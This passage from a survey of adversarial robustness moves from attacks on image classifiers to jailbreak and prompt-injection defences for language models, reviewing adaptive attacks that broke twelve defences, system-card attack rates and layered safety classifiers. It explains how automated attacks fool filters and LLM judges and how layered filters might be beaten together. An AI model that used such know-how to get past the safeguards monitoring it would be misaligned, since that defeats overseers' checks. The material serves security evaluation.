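| Attack | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 83.3% |
| ℓ2 | 81.2% |
| Colour shift | 74.8% |
| Bending | 70.7% |
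| ℓ∞ | 56.9% |
| Worst of the four for each picture | 55.3% |

The combined figure is only 1.6 points below the ℓ∞ result, so the ℓ∞ attack also broke most of the pictures that the other attacks broke. Running only the ℓ∞ attack would have come close to the combined figure here. This doesn't show that the same holds for networks trained on ℓ∞ alone, because this network was trained against all four attacks.

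Fine-tuning an existing network to resist new attacks was faster but less effective than training on all four attacks from the start. Training from the start took 14.6 hours, while several fine-tuning methods took between half an hour and 3.6 hours and left worst-case accuracies between 22.6% and 44.8%. Designers also have to know about an attack before they can train against it, and attackers will not tell them about new ones.

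### Blur, unfamiliar objects and misplaced confidence

Nobody chooses fog or camera noise to fool a classifier, so tests with such corruptions measure average performance. Croce and colleagues ran these tests on the models that RobustBench had collected by 2021. Adversarially trained networks, especially those trained for ℓ2, tended to be clearly more accurate than an ordinary network on pictures with common corruptions such as blur. Networks with higher robust accuracy also did better on new test pictures from other sources.

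This correlation is the best evidence that a leaderboard score predicts something beyond its own threat model, but the networks' general quality may explain part of it. Those with higher robust accuracy often had higher clean accuracy too, and a better classifier should do better on any similar set of images.

Other properties did not improve. A classifier should have low confidence on inputs outside its classes, such as a house number given to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. ℓ∞-trained networks were worse at this than ordinary ones, while ℓ2-trained networks were about the same.

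The ℓ∞-trained networks were also underconfident. Their confidence scores differed from their accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for an ordinary network. A network that is right 80% of the time might have a confidence of 59%. Rescaling the scores by one constant removes most of this error, but a user who relies on the raw scores to choose cases for human review would send far too many.

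Average accuracy can also hide classes on which a model is much less robust. Under ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy on "deer" fell much further than on most other classes. Differences between classes generally shrank as overall robust accuracy rose, though some training methods increased them.

### Is the small-change test at least necessary?

Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient". The evidence on sparse attacks supports the claim that it is not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary follows from the definition of robust accuracy only in some cases.

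A network's robust accuracy in the test is an upper bound on its accuracy against an attacker who can make every change the test allows and perhaps others, since extra options can only lower accuracy. A dishonest seller who uploads a product photograph is such an attacker, because the seller controls every pixel in the file. If a network scores 45% within 8/255, it can do no better than 45% against the seller, so a low score is enough to rule it out.

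Many attackers have less control than the small-change test assumes. Someone editing a malicious PDF could add keywords but not remove them. An opponent of a Go program can only make legal moves. A person with a sticker can't adjust the brightness of each pixel that a camera records, and the angle and lighting keep changing. A model could therefore fail the test and still withstand everything these attackers can do. Carlini and colleagues defend the test by arguing that a model which fails it will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. In these cases their claim is a prediction from experience, and experience so far supports it, since attackers beat both the PDF detectors and the Go programs within those constraints.

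A vulnerable classifier can also be part of a system that is safe enough, as in Facebook's layered defence against spam or Redwood Research's plan for catching bioterrorists. If the classifier fails the test, the system's safety depends on the other layers, so someone should attack those as well.

Training a model to resist ℓ∞-bounded changes can even help attackers who use other methods, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs. For a road-sign classifier or a malware scanner, evaluators would learn more by listing the changes an attacker can actually make, then searching that set as hard as researchers have searched the set of ℓ∞-bounded changes.

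## Have defences for language models repeated the pattern?

Evaluators of image classifiers can start by testing whether small changes to an image fool the classifier, but language models have no equivalent test because an attacker can type anything into a chatbot. Most of the research is on two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider hides in material the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows the outsider instead of the user. Prompt injection is most dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning it can use tools to send messages, run code or spend money.

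### Why robustness is harder to measure here

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, and a number limits how much the attacker can change the image. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that jailbreak research has neither a clear test of success nor a clear limit on the attacker. "Harmful" text has no formal definition, and non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. Harmful output may also give the attacker no new information, as when someone pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it.

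Limiting how much an attacker can change a picture makes sense because the right label depends on the picture, so replacing a cat with a dog isn't an interesting attack. But a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the question, so researchers have no natural reason to allow only small edits to a prompt. They also have no common limit to use when comparing defences.

Automatic search is much weaker on text than on images. The standard gradient attack, GCG, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find a string of only 20 tokens, and people often do better by trial and error. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that this weakness rules out a sanity check used in the image work, where an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed. Automatic attacks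 on language models have no such limit and still often fail, even against undefended models. When one fails, researchers therefore can't tell whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and attacks can fool the judge too. A defence can also look perfect if it filters answers with the same judge. Suppose an attack produces 100 harmful answers and the judge detects 80 of them. The defence blocks those 80 and lets the other 20 through. The evaluation then counts those 20 as harmless, so the reported attack success rate is zero.

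Developers of closed models also add patches without announcing them, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

Rando and colleagues see most of the same problems in prompt injection, but a successful attack is easier to verify there because a program can check, for example, whether the agent sent an email. Anthropic had another language model grade attacks on a web-browsing agent for Claude Opus 4.5, but used a program for Opus 4.6.

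### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2025) found that most designers of language-model defences no longer tested them against adaptive attacks, and instead either reran a fixed list of known attack prompts or used a generic automatic attack with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues judged this worse than the state of image research a decade earlier.

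The researchers tested twelve defences that used a wide range of techniques. Their attack methods were gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search, and an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work, followed the designers' test procedure, and added some benchmarks. They checked every reported success by hand to exclude attacks that had only fooled the automated judge.

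| Approach | Defence | What it does | Success of the new attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| | RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
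| | StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | Trains agents on prompt injections | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier looks for attacks | Over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | The same | 71% |
| Secrets | Data Sentinel | Checks whether an input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% |
| | MELON | Runs the agent again on a harmless task and looks for repeated actions | 95% |

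The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which the model performed instead of the user's. Most of the twelve defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The rate for MetaSecAlign had been 2% on a fixed set of attacks. The rates for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching were as low as 1% on the same benchmark before the attacks were adapted to them.

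The three defences based on training repeated a mistake made earlier with image classifiers. Classifiers trained on one-step attacks had no resistance to PGD. The language models were trained on attacks prepared in advance, and they had little or no resistance to new ones. Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when the attack runs inside the training loop.

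These tests gave the attacker some unusual advantages. The search attack on the filters used each filter's confidence score, which an outsider might not see. The researchers also did not tightly limit computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. But contestants with only limited information and feedback still succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated, including 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON. Secrecy gave MELON only modest protection, as the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without explicit knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

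On a selected set of cases, automated search broke 69% and the contestants broke all of them. The comparison favours the contestants, because a case counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. But the 69% is a rough estimate of how often the search finds a weakness that exists. By the formula in the third section, someone who was 90% sure that a new defence had a weakness should still be 74% sure after such a search failed.

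The twelve defences are not a random sample, and the table does not rank them because their results come from different benchmarks. Most were proposed in research papers as additions to a model, though Google's Model Armor is a commercial product. The table therefore shows little about what developers can achieve by training a leading model to resist attack.

### Fewer successful attacks on newer models

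The best evidence comes from system cards, the test reports that developers publish with new models. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with attacks that expert contestants had refined against leading models. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on several of those models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts 33.6%, and at least one of a hundred 63%. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* gives a figure of 87.8% at a hundred attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

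For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports attack success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. These are much lower than the rates for Opus 4.5 from less than a year earlier, but they come from a different test. Gray Swan developed the Agent Red Teaming benchmark and ran it for Opus 4.5. Anthropic's card shows the results in two charts. One covers only indirect injections, which reach the model through outside data, and the other adds direct attacks by users and jailbreaks, which raised success rates for every model. The Decoder doesn't specify which chart its figures come from.

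Anthropic later dropped this benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. It tested Opus 5 on the newer Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Gray Swan, the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards, and several developers helped build it. Anthropic tested its own models without their additional safeguards but tested the public versions of rival models, which may have had safeguards.

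The choice of test can change a model's score by a factor of nearly ten. The new benchmark builds on a public contest described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against Gray Swan's selected attacks, Opus 4.5 scored 4.7%, compared with 0.5% in the contest.

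Comparisons within one benchmark are more informative. On the new benchmark, the attack success rate within fifteen attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But contestants found these attacks in early 2026, before Opus 5 came out, so the benchmark tests Opus 5 on transferred attacks, which usually overstates robustness. Anthropic warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because contestants had attacked that model directly.

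Progress is also uneven. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings. Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, did better than Sonnet 5 on the new benchmark (2.6% against 5.9%, where lower is better). But in a browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 scenarios and against Sonnet 5 in nine.

Other developers publish less. VentureBeat found no attack success rates by number of attempts in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 or Google's for Gemini 3. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.5 covered only one kind of connection to outside data, using attacks OpenAI already knew. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate for direct injections and a higher one for attacks that arrive through tools. The public evidence of progress is therefore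 mostly about one company's models, and that company publishes most of it.

### What repeated attempts reveal

The third section's formula for the chance of catching an attacker over many queries also gives the attacker's chance of at least one success. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the attacker's chance would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The reported figures for Opus 4.5 were 33.6% and 63%, so repeated attempts must be much less effective in some cases than in others. A simple model with two groups fits these figures well. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases and no chance in the other 37%, the overall success rate is 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. By then the attacker would have succeeded in almost all the vulnerable cases, and more attempts of the same kind would add very little.

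But "never" applies only to the attacks in this test. A hundred attempts can't distinguish an immune case from one that breaks once in 5,000 attempts, and when one attack fails, similar ones tend to fail too. A new kind of attack could still break the resistant cases, as adaptive attacks broke the twelve defences.

Single attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, so the same calculation predicts a 38% success rate after fifteen attempts. The reported rate was 20%. For Opus 5, the calculation predicts about 3%, and the reported rate was 2.0%.

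A low average success rate can also hide one very weak case. In a test of Opus 5 operating a computer through its graphical interface, attackers made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in the same scenario, where about one in 13 attempts worked.

### A zero that did not last

This computer-use test uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that adapts as it learns which attacks work. Opus 4.5 initially withstood every attack when it used extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy and asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. All the rates below are for models with extended thinking and without additional safeguards.

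| Model | Version of the test | Single attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | Original attacker | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Stronger attacker | 28.0% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Stronger attacker | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | As reported with Opus 5 | 7.1% | 50% |
| Opus 5 | As reported with Opus 5 | 0.5% | 7.1% |

Like many image defences, Opus 4.5 appeared perfectly robust until a stronger attack showed that it was badly vulnerable. This time, though, the developer, Anthropic, looked for the stronger attack itself and published the worse figure. It had also said in the original card that it did not claim to have solved the problem.

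The later fall from 78.6% to 7.1% is more convincing than the benchmark result, because Anthropic says the attacker was optimised directly on the test cases. But 7.1% is one scenario out of 14. If the 14 were a random sample of such tasks, the true share could be from under 1% to 34%. A stronger attacker might also raise the figure again, as happened with Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's coding test is weaker in this respect because its attacker was trained on earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones. The attacker broke 13 of 40 scenarios with Opus 5 and 23 with Opus 4.8, but one trained against Opus 5 might have broken more.

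### Classifiers around the model

Developers also put classifiers around their models. Anthropic uses probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Some products add "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The table gives the number of scenarios attackers broke when the models used extended thinking.

| Test | Added safeguard | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
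| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | None | 23 | 8 | 13 |
| | Probes | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | None | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| | Probes | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | None | 81 | 71 | 11 |
| | Auto mode | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probes helped two of the three models in coding and made little difference in computer use. In two rows, the number of broken scenarios rose after Anthropic added the probes. The probes are unlikely to have caused the increase, so differences of one to three scenarios are probably noise.

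Auto mode had a far larger effect. It cut the number of broken browser scenarios from 71 to zero for Mythos 5, which was very vulnerable without it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on Opus 5's score of zero. Even for attacks like those in the test, zero out of 129 is consistent with a true rate of about 2% of scenarios. The attacks came from professional testers, who had ten attempts per scenario, but Anthropic doesn't state whether the testers could adapt their attacks to auto mode. Auto mode needs to be tested the way Nasr and colleagues tested filters. They broke them by telling the attacker how each filter had responded, and their attacks still worked when they combined several filters.

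Anthropic argues that the two layers fail independently, because one checks incoming text and the other checks outgoing actions. If each layer missed 10% of attacks, the two together would miss 1% if their failures were independent, but 10% if the same attacks fooled both. An attacker who knows about both layers will look for attacks that fool both, so the layers' independence has to be tested too.

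Filters also raise false alarms, a drawback that resembles lost clean accuracy. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its browser safeguards with new ones that raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. Attacks then succeeded in about three of 389 scenarios (0.77%), up from one (0.26%). Most users would probably accept the extra risk, since people tend to switch off a filter that keeps interrupting ordinary work.

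### Any success, or the cost of success?

Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence is not robust if any adaptive attack breaks it. They don't count a few days of computing as a real barrier, because an attacker can rent the hardware. Their standard is right for a paper that claims to have prevented an attack. It also suits the misuse cases in the third section, where one forbidden answer could contribute to a catastrophe.

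The strict standard is too blunt to apply to every deployed safeguard. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) says he thinks prompt injection cannot be prevented in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. One reader replied that the paper Schneier had linked to was about jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. If Schneier is right, though, every safeguard will fail the strict standard, even one that makes attacks a thousand times as expensive.

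Schwinn and colleagues propose including the attacker's effort in the threat model. Carlini and colleagues had refused to treat the number of PGD steps this way, because extra steps cost almost nothing. Failed attempts on a deployed system can cost much more if they alert the defender. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt exposes the attacker. If attempts are independent and the attacker continues until one of these happens, the chance of succeeding first is

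$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being caught (d = 5%), an attacker whose attempts succeed 4.7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding before being caught. If only 0.2% of attempts succeed, that chance falls to about 4%. Both safeguards can be broken, but the one with the 0.2% success rate is far more useful.

The calculation doesn't hold if the attacker can practise in private. Someone who buys access to the same agent can test attacks on a dummy inbox and send only the one that works. Anthropic replies that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they target, which makes practice less reliable but doesn't rule it out.

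A single prompt injection can also reach many victims. If 100,000 agents read a web page containing an injection that works 0.2% of the time, it will hijack about 200 of them. The attacker writes the page once, and no single victim sees repeated attempts, so even a low success rate can matter. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for attacks on Anthropic's browser extension as a meaningful risk.

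A useful measure of how hard a defence is to break would therefore include the skilled labour and computing needed to find the first working attack, how often that attack works again, and how soon the defender can stop it. Published results mostly report the number of attempts. In the public contest, a successful attack took about 200 attempts on average against Opus 4.5 and 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those averages mix experts with beginners and leave out the hours they spent. Any figure in expert hours would also soon be out of date, because AI agents that can attack defences themselves reduce the human labour needed.
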